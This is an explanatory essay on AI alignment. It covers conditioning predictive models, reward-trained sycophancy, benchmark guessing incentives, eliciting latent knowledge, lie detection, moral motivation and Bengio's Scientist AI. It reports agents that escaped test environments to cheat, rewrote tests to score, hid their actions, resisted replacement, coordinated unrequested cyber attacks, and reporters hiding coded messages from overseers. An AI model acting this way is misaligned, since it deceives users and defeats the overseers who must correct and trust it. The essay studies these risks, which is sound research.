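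Users could also divide a large problem into small ones that people would plausibly solve within a year, and run each separately. They couldn't feed one answer into the next prompt, because a year's research that appears overnight looks like the work of an AI. The risk also grows with the number of runs. If each run independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of predicting a hostile author, the chance that at least one of 1,000 runs does so is about 63 per cent.

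A user might ask the model how best to condition it. This asks for less than a full solution to alignment, but she would still need a reason to trust the answer. She might instead accept only proofs that a computer can check, which would give a hostile author fewer ways to deceive her. Hubinger and colleagues objected that people know how to verify very few of the things they want from a powerful AI in this way, and that an output can still manipulate anyone who reads it.

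The remaining option is to ask the model for less advanced work. Hubinger and colleagues think that with careful conditioning, a model could safely produce work as advanced as a group of very capable people might achieve in, say, five years under perfect conditions. A request for anything more advanced implies that an AI wrote it. They hoped such work would be enough to help people align the next generation of models, and in 2023 they considered careful conditioning the safest known way to get work of human or slightly superhuman quality from a language model.

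Hubinger and colleagues found a danger in how a model might explain its own data. It might infer that the data may come from a simulation run by a future AI, and so predict whatever that AI would make happen next. No choice of prompt seems able to fix this, because any evidence in the prompt could also appear in the simulation. They would prefer a model with a fixed idea of which physical process produces its data, but they thought developers would need to look inside the model to be confident that it had one.

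### Training for approval and success

Developers usually train a pretrained model further with reinforcement learning, rewarding it when people like its answer or when a program confirms that it has completed a task.

Suppose the model is rewarded when readers approve of a harbour notice, and that they approve of "The ferry is early" 60 per cent of the time and "The ferry is late" 40 per cent of the time. If the model writes "early" with probability *r*, its average reward is 0.6*r* + 0.4(1 − *r*), or 0.4 + 0.2*r*. This rises until *r* reaches 1, so the model gets the most reward by always writing "early", although the ferry is usually late. Its probabilities now describe how to please readers, whereas under log loss they were forecasts of what a text would contain.

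Real models show some evidence of this change. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* reproduces OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, a model from 2023, on multiple-choice questions. After pretraining, the model's probabilities closely matched how often its answers were right, but they matched less closely after reinforcement learning.

In September 2026 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who proposes Scientist AI as a remedy, used this change to explain a series of incidents. In the preceding months, AI agents had escaped from their test environments to cheat on tasks, tried to avoid detection, and worked together on cyber attacks that nobody had asked for. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio traces this behaviour to how companies train the models.

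Bengio thinks goal-seeking in language models comes partly from pretraining, because a model that imitates people who pursue goals will also reproduce patterns of pursuing goals. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for reasoning to answers that can be checked, completing tasks with software tools, and behaving in ways that human raters approve of. After training ends, the model keeps acting as if the rewards were still coming. Bengio explains that words such as "seek" and "try" are shorthand and do not imply that the model is conscious.

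Flattery is his most familiar example. Raters often prefer text that agrees with them to text that is true, so training on their approval can produce a model that confirms a user's false beliefs. Training can reward cheating for a similar reason. Suppose an agent earns one point when its program passes a set of tests, and an honest attempt would succeed 60 per cent of the time. If rewriting the tests earns the point unless someone notices, the agent does better by rewriting them whenever the chance of being noticed is below 40 per cent.

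Bengio also thinks this training may explain why some models resist replacement. Self-preservation is a common theme in the human writing they imitate, as well as an instrumental goal. Agents with overlapping goals likewise gain from communicating and helping each other.

He offers these explanations as hypotheses. They fit the record of what training rewards, and they lead him to expect models to behave worse as they become more capable, because a more capable model is better at finding whatever earns the reward. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, had a similar impression of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), he judged it very good at pursuing what an AI grader would rate highly, even where the user wanted something else.

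### Is the model still predicting somebody?

Hubinger and colleagues, however, had thought that a model might remain a predictor after reinforcement learning, with the training changing only what it predicts. If so, a model that lies may be predicting a character who lies, and developers should ask why it predicts that character.

The mathematics gives this idea some support. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the pretrained model's probabilities. The model then does best by multiplying each pretrained probability by a factor that grows with the reward, and rescaling the results to add up to 1. If the factor for "early" is four times the factor for "late", the probability of "early" rises from 0.3 to about 0.63. A forecaster would make the same change after seeing evidence that was four times as likely if the ferry was early as if it was late.

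With a weak penalty, the factor for "early" might be 1,000 times as large, and the model would write "early" 99.8 per cent of the time. One can still describe this as a prediction based on very strong evidence, but what the model learned in pretraining now has almost no effect on the choice. The two diagnoses may therefore differ mainly over how much reinforcement learning has changed the model.

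If the model is still a predictor, careful conditioning might keep it predicting what honest people would write. Hubinger and colleagues concede that none of their methods for making the model safe apply if it is not a predictor. They wrote in 2023 that nobody understood when a model would be a predictor and when it would not.

*Agents of Chaos*, a study of AI agents built with the open-source program OpenClaw, looks for the causes of failure outside the model. OpenClaw connects a language model to tools, messaging channels and a lasting memory, and lets it act on a person's authority. The study argues that these connections create new ways to fail, because a small misunderstanding can turn into an action that nobody can undo. This explains well how an ordinary mistake could delete someone's files, but it does much less to explain why an agent would hide what it had done.

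### Why guessing pays

Of the rewards Bengio lists, the reward for correct answers to checkable questions looks closest to an epistemic objective, because whether an answer is correct doesn't depend on whether it flatters anyone. But rewarding correct answers alone doesn't make a model report its uncertainty honestly.

Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with probability *p* of being right averages *p* points if it answers and none if it declines, so to maximize its score it should guess whenever *p* is above zero. Even a random guess at a stranger's birthday earns an average of 1/365 of a point.

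Kalai and his colleagues examined ten popular tests of language models and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth graded answers on a scale from 1 to 10, but could score "I don't know" below a fair answer with invented details. They doubt that adding a few special tests for made-up answers would help much while the main tests keep rewarding guesses.

Their solution is to charge for wrong answers. If a wrong answer costs *k* points, the expected score for answering is

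*p* − *k*(1 − *p*)

Declining still scores zero, so answering is better only if *p* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). To make this threshold equal a chosen level of confidence *t*, the test must set

*k* = *t*/(1 − *t*)

| Cost of a wrong answer | Confidence needed to answer | Expected score when 60% sure | Expected score when 95% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Above 0% | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 1 | Above 50% | 0.20 | 0.90 |
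| 3 | Above 75% | −0.60 | 0.80 |
| 9 | Above 90% | −3.00 | 0.50 |

(The paper gives the cost for 75 per cent as 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

Kalai and his colleagues want every test to state the confidence threshold in its instructions, as some school examinations do. A model can then answer a pub quiz more freely than a question about drug doses. Without a stated threshold, no single level of caution would be best for both.

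This scheme also avoids the failure in which models learned to answer "Unknown" with zero confidence. A model that always declines to answer scores zero, and it can score higher only by giving answers that are likely to be right.

### How often leading models guess

The firm Artificial Analysis measures guessing with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro boast best-in-class multimodal reasoning* defines the test's "hallucination rate" as the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, including refusals to answer.

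In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 59 per cent at maximum effort, the setting at which it reasons most before answering, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 answered a larger share of questions correctly, so GPT-6.2 Astra guessed often despite knowing a great deal.

Suppose two models each answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly, one with this rate and a more cautious one with a rate of 4 per cent. The first gives 236 wrong answers and declines 164 questions, while the second gives 16 wrong answers and declines 384. A test that counts only correct answers would give both 600 points. If the test also deducted three points for each wrong answer, the first model would score −108 and the second 552.

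The rates can change quickly. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 88 per cent, and Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributed a later Google model's gains partly to fewer hallucinations. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had cut its rate from 92 to 51 per cent with GPT-6 Astra. The rate then rose to 59 per cent with GPT-6.2 Astra. Such large changes between models suggest that developers can reduce frequent guessing, and that it is not an unavoidable result of learning from text.

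Hallucination rates from different tests are hard to compare. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reported that OpenAI's announcement first gave a rate of 4.2 per cent for GPT-6 Astra and then, within hours, 2 per cent. Artificial Analysis chooses difficult questions and calculates its rates from only those that a model fails to answer correctly, so its rates are much higher.

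Artificial Analysis also gives developers a reason to discourage guessing. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* allots 15 per cent of the overall ranking score to AA-Omniscience, with 10 points for accuracy and 5 for a low hallucination rate. Suppose a model knows 60 answers in 100 and has a one in ten chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it declines to answer those 40, it earns 11 points, 6 for accuracy and all 5 for not hallucinating. If it guesses, it gets about four more right, but it gets the other 36 wrong and so loses all 5 points for not hallucinating, which leaves it with 6.4.

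Guessing can be useful in programming, as Artificial Analysis (2025) pointed out when it introduced the test, because the user can run the code to see whether it works. But a made-up date or drug dose gives the reader no sign that it is wrong.

Not every wrong answer on this test is dishonest. A model that gives the wrong date may be bluffing, or its internal probabilities may strongly favour that date because its training text contained a mistake. Both kinds of error count equally towards the 59 per cent. A penalty for wrong answers discourages bluffing, but it can't correct a mistaken belief the model holds confidently.

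## Whether an accurate AI would learn and follow human intentions

A model that was right about everything would also be right about what people want. Some people conclude that accuracy includes alignment, so a sufficiently accurate AI would do what people intend. Whether a patient wants to go home, or what a council meant by "improve the traffic", is a fact about the world, like the height of a mountain. On this view, an AI that seeks all truths will eventually learn these facts, perhaps better than the people concerned know them, so nobody needs to write human values down.

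To follow human intentions, an AI has to learn what people want, report it truthfully and act on it. A confidence trickster often understands his victims' hopes better than their friends do, but he doesn't tell them the truth or give them what they want.

### Learning what people want

A capable AI would probably learn a great deal about what humans want. People write about what they want all the time, and language models learn from their writing. For example, GPT-4o predicted that people would object to a plan to cure cancer by giving everyone tumours.

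But an AI with limited time and computing power can't learn all truths at once, and aiming for accuracy doesn't require it to study people's wishes before the moons of Neptune. The order matters because the AI could cause harm before it learns what people want. The knowledge-seeking agent that breaks a dam to see how a town reacts may learn only afterward that the residents didn't want a flood.

People are also undecided about some of what they want, and an agent that gains from a more predictable world can improve its score by influencing what they decide. Suppose a woman has two job offers and a 0.6 chance of taking the first. If the agent persuades her until the chance is 0.95, its expected Brier loss falls from 0.24 to about 0.05, but she may end up in the wrong job. People can be influenced this way partly because, as Petersen (2020) notes in *Machines learning values*, they sometimes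 discover what they value only by observing their own behaviour.

An AI cannot infer a human wish from data that contains no evidence of it. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a method for drawing out a model's existing knowledge without human labels. To show the method's limits, the researchers pretended to prefer any poem containing the word "sun" and asked a model only which of two poems was better. The method failed, as they expected, because the model had no way of knowing this preference. An AI would have to ask people about such preferences, and it would need a reason to ask.

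### The diamond in the vault

Even if the AI has learned the facts that people care about, they still have to get it to report those facts. Researchers call this problem *eliciting latent knowledge*, where latent knowledge is what a model represents internally but does not necessarily report. The name comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), which explains the problem with a story about a diamond.

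The SmartVault is a building full of machinery that protects a diamond. Its owners don't know how to operate all of the machinery, so an AI operates it. One part of the AI is a predictor trained on camera footage. Given some video and a possible sequence of actions, it predicts what the camera will show next. Another part searches through many sequences of actions and carries out the one whose predicted video looks best to people.

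Some plans keep a thief out, while others let him take the diamond but leave a picture of it in front of the camera. If the best plan for stopping the thief has a 0.90 chance of ending with a diamond on the screen, and the plan with the picture has a 0.99 chance, the search will choose the plan with the picture.

The predictor's forecast of the video is correct. It must have represented the picture and the theft in some form, or it could not predict what the camera would show if the picture fell down. The owners need to know about the theft, and the video doesn't show it.

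The owners could install more cameras, and Christiano and colleagues think this is sensible. But a more capable search may find plans that fool the new cameras too, in which case the owners would have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own security system.

### Two reporters

Asking the AI would be better. Engineers can add a *reporter*, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on its stand?" They train it on cases easy enough for people to be sure of the answer, such as those in which a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is clumsy. They hope the reporter will still answer honestly when people can't tell what happened.

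This training could produce either of two kinds of reporter. A *direct translator* puts the predictor's information into human terms. For example, if the predictor represents what is at each point in space, the translator finds the diamond's location and works out whether a person would call it "in the vault", "in the thief's bag" or "out of the country". A *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after seeing the actions and the video, and reports that.

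| What happens | What the video shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? | Can people label the case correctly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody breaks in | The diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond in full view | An empty stand | No | No | Yes |
| A thief tapes up a crooked photograph | An obvious fake | No | No | Yes |
| A thief puts up a perfect picture | The diamond | No | Yes | No |

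The two reporters give different answers only for the perfect picture, and the engineers can't train on that case because they would label it wrongly. If they train on 10,000 easy cases with correct labels, neither reporter makes any errors, so the training score doesn't favor the honest one.

Mistakes in the labels make training more likely to select the human simulator. Like the mistakes in Grok's answer key, they reward a model for repeating them, which the simulator does and the direct translator does not. If training selects the simulator, asking questions won't help the owners, because the search will choose the perfect picture and the reporter will report that the diamond is safe.

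A reporter that answers questions about human wishes can fail in the same way. If somebody asks a human simulator what the residents of a town want, it gives the answer that the questioner would believe. Scott Alexander's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* imagines somebody asking such a model for an important superintelligent insight. The model replies that the questioner's rivals are to blame for everything, which delights the questioner.

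### Attempts to favour the honest reporter

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, which had published the story of the vault, offered prizes for ways to make training produce the direct translator. *ELK prize results* reports that the center received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000, but could still think of a way for each of the main approaches to fail.

Engineers might penalise reporters whose answers jump when the predictor's state has barely changed. Suppose a thief raises a screen showing a film of the undisturbed room. He takes a second to raise it on his first attempt and halves the time on each later attempt. By the tenth, he needs only about two thousandths of a second, and the screen goes up between two frames of the video. Almost nothing in the vault has changed since the ninth attempt, but a human simulator switches from "stolen" to "safe".

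The Alignment Research Center answered that a predictor might represent the world as a list of sentences. Adding the word "not" changes a sentence only slightly but reverses its meaning. With such a predictor, a small change in the list could greatly change the honest reporter's answers, so the penalty would apply to the honest reporter.

Another approach was to reward a reporter if its answers helped a second AI with some task, since true answers ought to be more useful. But a reporter could hide coded messages to the second AI in its answers to questions that nobody can check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon.

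These counterexamples show that the proposals are not guaranteed to work. They are much weaker evidence that the proposals would fail on a real model, because the center looked for the worst case without considering how likely it was.

### Can correct feedback guarantee honesty?

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned the story of the two reporters into a theorem. They call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the one the AI considers most probable. For an AI that is capable enough and has enough information, the truthful answer and the honest answer are the same, so rewarding truthful answers looks like a good way to train for honesty.

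The problem arises when the AI faces questions that its evaluator can't judge. In one example, an engineer labels pieces of computer code as correct or incorrect, and a model learns to predict the labels. Every label used in training is right. The model is then given code with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to notice. It will report the flaw if it learned to judge code, but it will call the code correct if it learned to predict what the engineer would say.

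Friedl and colleagues proved that if the evaluator makes mistakes in training that a model can learn to predict, any model that earns the best possible score in all circumstances must be dishonest, because it has to copy the mistakes. They also proved that if the evaluator is always right in training but would be wrong in some other situation, training may still produce a model that simulates the evaluator. The second result assumes that training does not favor any model over others that perform equally well.

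So feedback on behaviour alone can't guarantee honesty, but the theorem doesn't show how likely dishonesty is. Real training methods do favour some solutions over others, often the simpler ones. If translating the model's knowledge is simpler than imitating a human judge, training may produce an honest model in practice, but nobody knows which is simpler for a very capable model. The theorem doesn't rule out methods that examine a model's internal workings. Friedl and colleagues say their results also apply to systems that are not agents, including Scientist AI, whose designers offer a partial answer.

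### Tests on real models

Existing language models sometimes give false answers to questions they can answer correctly. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) found that Chinese models often make false statements about politically sensitive subjects, such as the Tiananmen protests, but occasionally answer correctly. No method the researchers tried eliminated all the false statements.

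It is hard to establish that a model is lying. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) point out in *Did you lie?* that a model trained to say that the sky is green may have come to believe it, or may repeat the sentence by reflex. They found little evidence that earlier models of this kind held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding.

They therefore trained 13 models whose written reasoning reveals the hidden belief. One has the belief that its user is a woman. When the user asks for a French translation of a sentence about going to the bakery, it writes "je suis allée", with the feminine ending. When she asks whether it thinks she is male or female, it replies that it has no information about her gender.

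Cooney and colleagues then tested four lie detectors. Three of them used a model's internal activity or the probabilities it gave to certain answers. Their accuracy was typically 0.81 to 0.85 on models that had only been instructed to lie, but 0.50 to 0.65 on the models trained to lie (guessing scores 0.5). The fourth detector, a language model that reads the written reasoning, scored 0.82 on the trained models. That score overstates its accuracy, because the researchers had chosen models whose reasoning revealed their lies. Cooney and colleagues conclude that no current detector can support confident claims about what a model believes.

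Models in other tests may also have been too easy to catch. Finke and Bhatnagar (2026), in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, trained models to find security flaws in software but to withhold any flaw the overseer did not seem to know about. This is similar to the vault example, where the bad reporter is accurate only as long as people can check. Their strongest model could still find the flaws, but it resisted attempts to extract the answers much better than earlier models did. This makes it a more useful test and shows that training can make latent knowledge harder to extract.

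### Methods that do without human judgement

If human labels teach a model to imitate human mistakes, researchers can try to do without the labels. The method that failed on the poems about the sun looks for a set of answers that are logically consistent and help to predict one another. On a task at which language models are much better than people, it reached 80 per cent accuracy, matching training on correct labels, while human annotators managed about 60 per cent. This is encouraging because it means researchers can sometimes elicit a model's knowledge without labels from people who share it.

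But the answers that fit together best are not necessarily true. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) gave a model pairs of solutions to school mathematics problems, one right and one wrong. When they added a character who agreed with one solution, chosen at random, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than ten percentage points. In another test, they asked whether political statements were factually correct, and nearly all the methods sorted the statements by political leaning instead.

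In both tests, something other than truth was more prominent in the model. The result with the character is especially worrying, because a method that picks up what somebody in the text believes has found something very like the human simulator. Canavan and colleagues add that people would use these methods where they have no correct answers to check against, so a failure might go unnoticed until it did serious damage.

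Another idea is to keep the flawed feedback but tell the model how that feedback is flawed. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a small language model that had to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was right. Correcting a wrong answer earned one point. Agreeing with it earned between 0.5 and 1.5 points, depending on how gullible the imagined evaluator was, so training often rewarded the model more for agreeing than for correcting. The prompt always described the evaluator's gullibility. After training, the researchers told the model that the evaluator was not gullible at all, a level of gullibility that never appeared in training.

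The model then agreed with 22 per cent of wrong answers, compared with 48 per cent for a model that had the same training without the descriptions. But the method didn't work in three of the nine training runs. One-digit sums are also very different from questions that no evaluator can answer, though training with weak judges and then describing a better one seems worth testing on harder problems.

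Christiano still regards the problem as open. In 2026 he announced in *Returning to ARC* that he was again running the Alignment Research Center, and he estimated a 20 to 30 per cent chance that existing methods of aligning and controlling AI will break down before AI is broadly superhuman. The center hopes to explain step by step why a neural network behaves as it does in training, and to use that explanation to predict its behaviour elsewhere. This could reveal, for example, a model that tells the truth only when it believes it is in training. Christiano gives the center about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time.

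### The dopamine drip

An AI that knew what people wanted and honestly told them so might still not do it. In the early 2010s, writers on AI risk argued over a thought experiment in which people tell a superintelligence to make humans happy, and it puts everyone on a permanent drip of dopamine, a brain chemical involved in pleasure and motivation.

The AI researcher Richard Loosemore thought this story was absurd. The machine in it can outwit the whole human race, yet it thinks it is making people happy while every one of them begs it to stop. He called it a "dumb superintelligence". To defeat people who want to unplug it, the machine must understand many subtle things about them. Much of human literature is about the contradictions in our ideas of happiness, and almost anyone who has read some of it would know that people expect a say in what makes them happy. Loosemore thought that anyone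 who expects a machine to fail this test so badly and still pass all the harder ones must explain why.

Rob Bensinger replied in a 2013 LessWrong essay, "The genie knows, but doesn't care." When a wish goes wrong, people assume the genie was too stupid to understand it, too weak to grant it, or cruel. Bensinger added the possibility that the genie understands the wish perfectly but has some other goal.

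He explained how this could happen by distinguishing the simple AI that programmers first build from the superintelligence it later becomes. The programmers have to give the first AI a goal before it can understand what they mean, and they can't define happiness precisely themselves. Suppose they settle for a measurement of dopamine. Years later, the AI has improved itself and knows exactly what they meant. But it judges every proposed change by the goal it already has, so it would reject a switch to real happiness because that would mean less dopamine. The programmers also can't ask the superintelligence how to write the goal, since they have to write it before the superintelligence exists.

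Loosemore thought his critics had misunderstood him. He said he was objecting to people assuming a design that behaves incoherently in one area and brilliantly in every other. He said he had not claimed that an AI too dumb to understand an instruction must be too dumb to be dangerous. A participant in a later discussion defended him, saying an AI could be built to switch to a safe mode whenever its definition of happiness conflicted with what it had learned about happiness.

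Whether the AI's plan conflicts with its goal depends on what the goal refers to. If the goal is to do what the speaker meant, Loosemore is right that the AI can't coherently start the drip while expecting everyone to object, but it can if the goal is to raise a number on a dopamine meter. Another participant made the same point with a machine that burns a strawberry plant to get the strawberries off, which it could do while knowing how people normally pick fruit. The same participant doubted the safe mode, because an AI that stopped whenever a plan clashed with normal human experience might refuse to help cure ageing.

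Even if Loosemore is right about the dopamine drip, his argument does little to show that an AI that aims only at accuracy would be safe. He was discussing an AI whose instructions mention human happiness, so it could at least use its understanding of happiness to correct a misreading of them. An instruction to be accurate doesn't mention people, so an AI can interpret it exactly as its designers meant it and still have no reason to care what anybody wants.

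### Do language models change the argument?

People now give AI systems instructions in ordinary language, and the systems usually interpret them sensibly. A chatbot asked how to make people happy is unlikely to recommend the drip. Some participants in the LessWrong discussion therefore think that Bensinger's argument applies only to AIs with hand-written goals. They add that the argument shows at most that an AI might ignore what people mean, not that it very probably would.

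Developers can now also use a model's understanding of ethics to shape its behaviour. They have the model criticise and revise its own answers against written principles, then train it on the revised answers. In 2013 it was hard to see how anyone could use an AI's understanding in this way before the AI was already dangerous.

This seems to be a real change, because part of the old worry was that nobody could define human values in code, and developers no longer have to. The rest of the worry was about motives, and the evidence about those is much less reassuring. An agent that rewrites its tests to get a better score can often explain, if asked, that the programmer wanted a working program. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano says that modern AI systems are not aligned with human intent, and he expects more powerful ones to take unintended actions to succeed at a task or appear to succeed.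 Knowing what the programmer wants even helps such an agent, because it needs to know what a successful result would look like.

### Moral knowledge and moral motivation

Moral truths might differ from other facts about people if nobody could grasp them without being motivated to act on them. Dung examines two arguments of this kind in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*

One argument is that moral reasoning is part of intelligence. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that a superintelligence would be better than people at every kind of thinking, including judging whether its goals make sense, so it should notice that making paperclips is not worthwhile. Peter Railton suggests that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to ethical considerations may depend on each other, and cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths as support.

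Dung grants that a superintelligence might be the best moral philosopher in the world. But the orthogonality thesis is about goals, and an AI could know what it ought to do without wanting to do it. An AI that wants only paperclips has no motive to act on its moral conclusions. It could reconsider its goal, but it would usually expect doing so to result in fewer paperclips.

*Orthogonality*, part of the online supplement to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, makes a similar point about an AI that wants tiny titanium cubes. It could get top marks in an ethics exam and go on making cubes. The supplement compares morality to humour. An AI could learn to predict exactly which jokes people will laugh at, and this would not make it want to hear any.

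Moral realists can answer this by appealing to *moral internalism*, the view that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something is at least somewhat motivated to do it. If internalism is correct, and there are moral truths that a superintelligence can know, it seems that a superintelligence must be motivated to act morally. This would support Häggström's suggestion that a superintelligence might come to act on objective moral truths.

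Both premises have substantial support among specialists. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, about 65 per cent of specialists in the nature of morality accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41 per cent towards internalism. Fewer probably hold both, since realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, as Dung notes. Many internalists also accept only a weaker version, in which moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and an AI may be neither.

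Dung thinks the argument fails even with the strong version. Internalists accept that a professor of ethics could write brilliantly about duty without feeling any motivation to do her own duty. They say she isn't making genuine moral judgements, perhaps because she uses "ought" only to report what other people call right. Internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement and doesn't predict how intelligent beings will act. If a superintelligence says that killing is wrong and then kills everyone, internalists conclude that its statement wasn't a sincere judgement, which Dung notes is not comforting.

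A realist could still reply that such an AI is missing some truths, and that an AI seeking *all* truths would want to make genuine moral judgements. To make them, it would have to acquire moral motives. But those motives might stop it from breaking dams and seizing computers, and so from learning a great deal else. An agent that cares only about accuracy would probably not give that up for a few more truths.

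### How knowing people's wishes helps

An accurate model of human wishes is nevertheless very useful to anyone who wants to give an AI a goal beyond accuracy. Petersen discusses Bostrom's example of an AI whose goal is to realise the values that somebody has described in a sealed envelope, which the AI hasn't read. As the AI learns more about the writer, it guesses the contents better, and its behaviour improves although its goal never changes. From the start, it has little incentive to harm people, because the description probably forbids it.

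Suppose a council asks an AI of this kind to improve the traffic, and the AI considers closing a street. If the residents would like the closure, it is worth 5 points, and if they would hate it, it costs 10. An AI with a poor understanding of the residents gives them a 70 per cent chance of liking it. The expected value is

0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 10 = 0.5

so the AI closes the street. An AI that knows them better puts the chance at 20 per cent. The expected value is then −7, and it leaves the street open. Better knowledge has prevented a mistake, but only because the goal gives points for what the residents want. For an AI that aims only at accuracy, the closure is worth nothing either way, whatever probability it gives.

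Honest answers would help in a similar way. Christiano and colleagues argue that even answers to a narrow range of questions may be enough to define an acceptable goal for a very powerful AI. People would not have to explain everything they value if they could reliably find out, for example, whether the diamond was still in the vault.

Petersen warns that an AI which keeps revising its idea of the goal in the envelope may drift towards a version that is easy to achieve, much as people decide they never wanted something they can't get. Somebody also has to make the AI care about the envelope in the first place.

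### The basin of attraction

Designers might not have to get that first step exactly right. In *value learning*, an AI treats human values as something to discover, as in the envelope example. If it begins close enough to caring about the right thing, it can find and correct its own errors. Its goals then move towards human values, as a ball rolls to the bottom of a basin from anywhere inside the rim.

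The essay *Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment* argues that any sufficiently capable AI whose goals are close to human values would learn and follow human intentions, even if nobody designed it as a value learner. Such an AI could work out that its fallible makers probably made mistakes when they built it, and conclude that it should find out what they really wanted and change itself accordingly.

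Much of the essay's argument depends on the word "purpose". According to the essay, living things get their purposes from evolution, while the things they make have the purposes their makers intended. A beaver's dam is there to keep the water deep, so if it has a hole, the beaver ought to mend it. An AI is also a made thing, so its purpose is whatever its designers intended, or should have intended if they made a mistake. An AI that understood this would see its own faults, like the hole in the dam, as defects that ought to be mended.

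An accurate AI would presumably learn what its designers intended, but knowing their intentions would not necessarily make it want to fulfil them. People know that evolution shaped sexual desire because it led to children, and they use contraception anyway. The essay's answer would be that people, unlike an AI, are products of evolution. But that difference in where their purposes come from doesn't explain why knowing about a purpose would motivate an AI to pursue it.

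The essay admits that the AI needs some good will at the start, and it lists three requirements. The AI must be willing to change its goals, although its present goals will always give it a reason not to. It must also understand that people want it to be aligned with them, and care about that. Finally, the AI and the people working with it must be capable enough to make progress, since working out human values and building them into a machine is a large research project.

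Accuracy helps with the research and helps the AI understand what people want, but it does not make the AI care about it. The outcome depends on where the AI starts, as with the start-up whose forecast settled at 0.1 or 0.9 depending on whether it began below or above 0.8. If an AI starts close enough to human values, further correction brings it closer, but an AI that cares only about accuracy starts too far away, and learning more gives it no reason to adopt those values.

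A language model may start closer to the basin, because it has learned from people who care about one another and developers have trained it to be helpful. If that puts it inside the basin, the essay's optimism may be justified for such systems. But nobody has measured how wide the basin is, and the second requirement is hard to check from outside, since a model that cares what people want may give the same answers as one that has only learned to predict which answers they approve of.

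## Scientist AI: training a predictor with no stake in outcomes

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes building an AI with no preferences about what happens, instead of trying to make an AI care about people. This design, called Scientist AI, would only estimate probabilities, and people would decide separately what counts as harm. Its intended uses are speeding up research, checking AI agents' proposed actions before the agents act, and helping people build more advanced AI safely.

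In June 2025 Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to build Scientist AI. In an overview from March 2026, Fornasiere and colleagues compare their ideal to gravity, which pulls an apple down the same way no matter who is asleep under the tree. They treat agency as a matter of degree that depends on what a system can do, whether it prefers some outcomes to others, and how intelligent it is. Scientist AI would be highly intelligent, but it could do very little and would have no preferences. Bengio and colleagues turn this idea into a mathematical argument in a longer paper, last revised in July 2026.

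### From a blog post to an answer

To see how the parts of the design work together, suppose a blogger writes on 3 March that Harbour Bank cannot repay its depositors, and a journalist asks Scientist AI whether this is true.

Before training, software *contextualizes* the post by recording who said what and when. The training data contain the statement "The blogger wrote on 3 March that Harbour Bank cannot repay its depositors", which is true even if the bank is sound. Only direct measurements, computed results and proven statements enter the data as plain facts.

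If a thousand people copied the post, a language model trained on the copies would become more likely to repeat the claim. A predictor trained on contextualized data would mostly learn about the people who copied the post. Likewise, it would treat a fraudster's e-mail as evidence about the fraudster rather than as an example to imitate.

The *predictor* is a neural network that estimates how likely a statement is to be true. It is trained to approximate the Bayesian posterior, given the records and a prior that favours simple explanations. The predictor receives the journalist's question in the plain form reserved for facts: "Harbour Bank cannot repay its depositors." A question about what people say would have a different form.

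Very few records state plain facts about whether a bank can pay, so the predictor has to learn about such facts indirectly. An *explainer* helps by proposing hidden facts that could account for what people said. Whenever somebody makes a claim, the truth of the claim itself must be among the proposals. For this post, the explainer also proposes that the blogger has bet on the bank's shares falling. The predictor then judges the possibilities:

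| Hidden facts | Probability before the post | Chance that the blogger would write it | Probability after the post |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank cannot pay | 2% | 50% | 13% |
| The bank can pay, and the blogger has a bet | 29.4% | 20% | 78% |
| The bank can pay, and the blogger has no bet | 68.6% | 1% | 9% |

The last column is the product of the two before it, rescaled to add up to 1. The answer to the journalist's question is therefore 13 per cent. If the predictor had ruled out a bet, the answer would have been about 51 per cent, so a good explanation can change the answer a great deal. In practice, the explainer would propose several sets of hidden facts, and the system would average the predictor's answers. The user could read the proposed facts along with the final figure.

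Before the answer reaches the journalist, it must pass a *guardrail*. People have already named an event that they want to avoid, such as a run on the bank, and the guardrail uses the predictor to estimate how likely that event is if the system answers and if it doesn't. It compares the two probabilities by their log-odds, which for a probability *p* are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Suppose publishing the figure of 13 per cent would raise the chance of a run from 2 to 9 per cent. The odds would rise from 1:49 to about 1:10, and the log-odds by about 1.6. If the designers had set the limit on this increase at 1, the system would withhold its answer. If a regulator asked in private, the chance of a run might rise only to 2.1 per cent, which would add 0.05 to the log-odds, so the regulator would get an answer.

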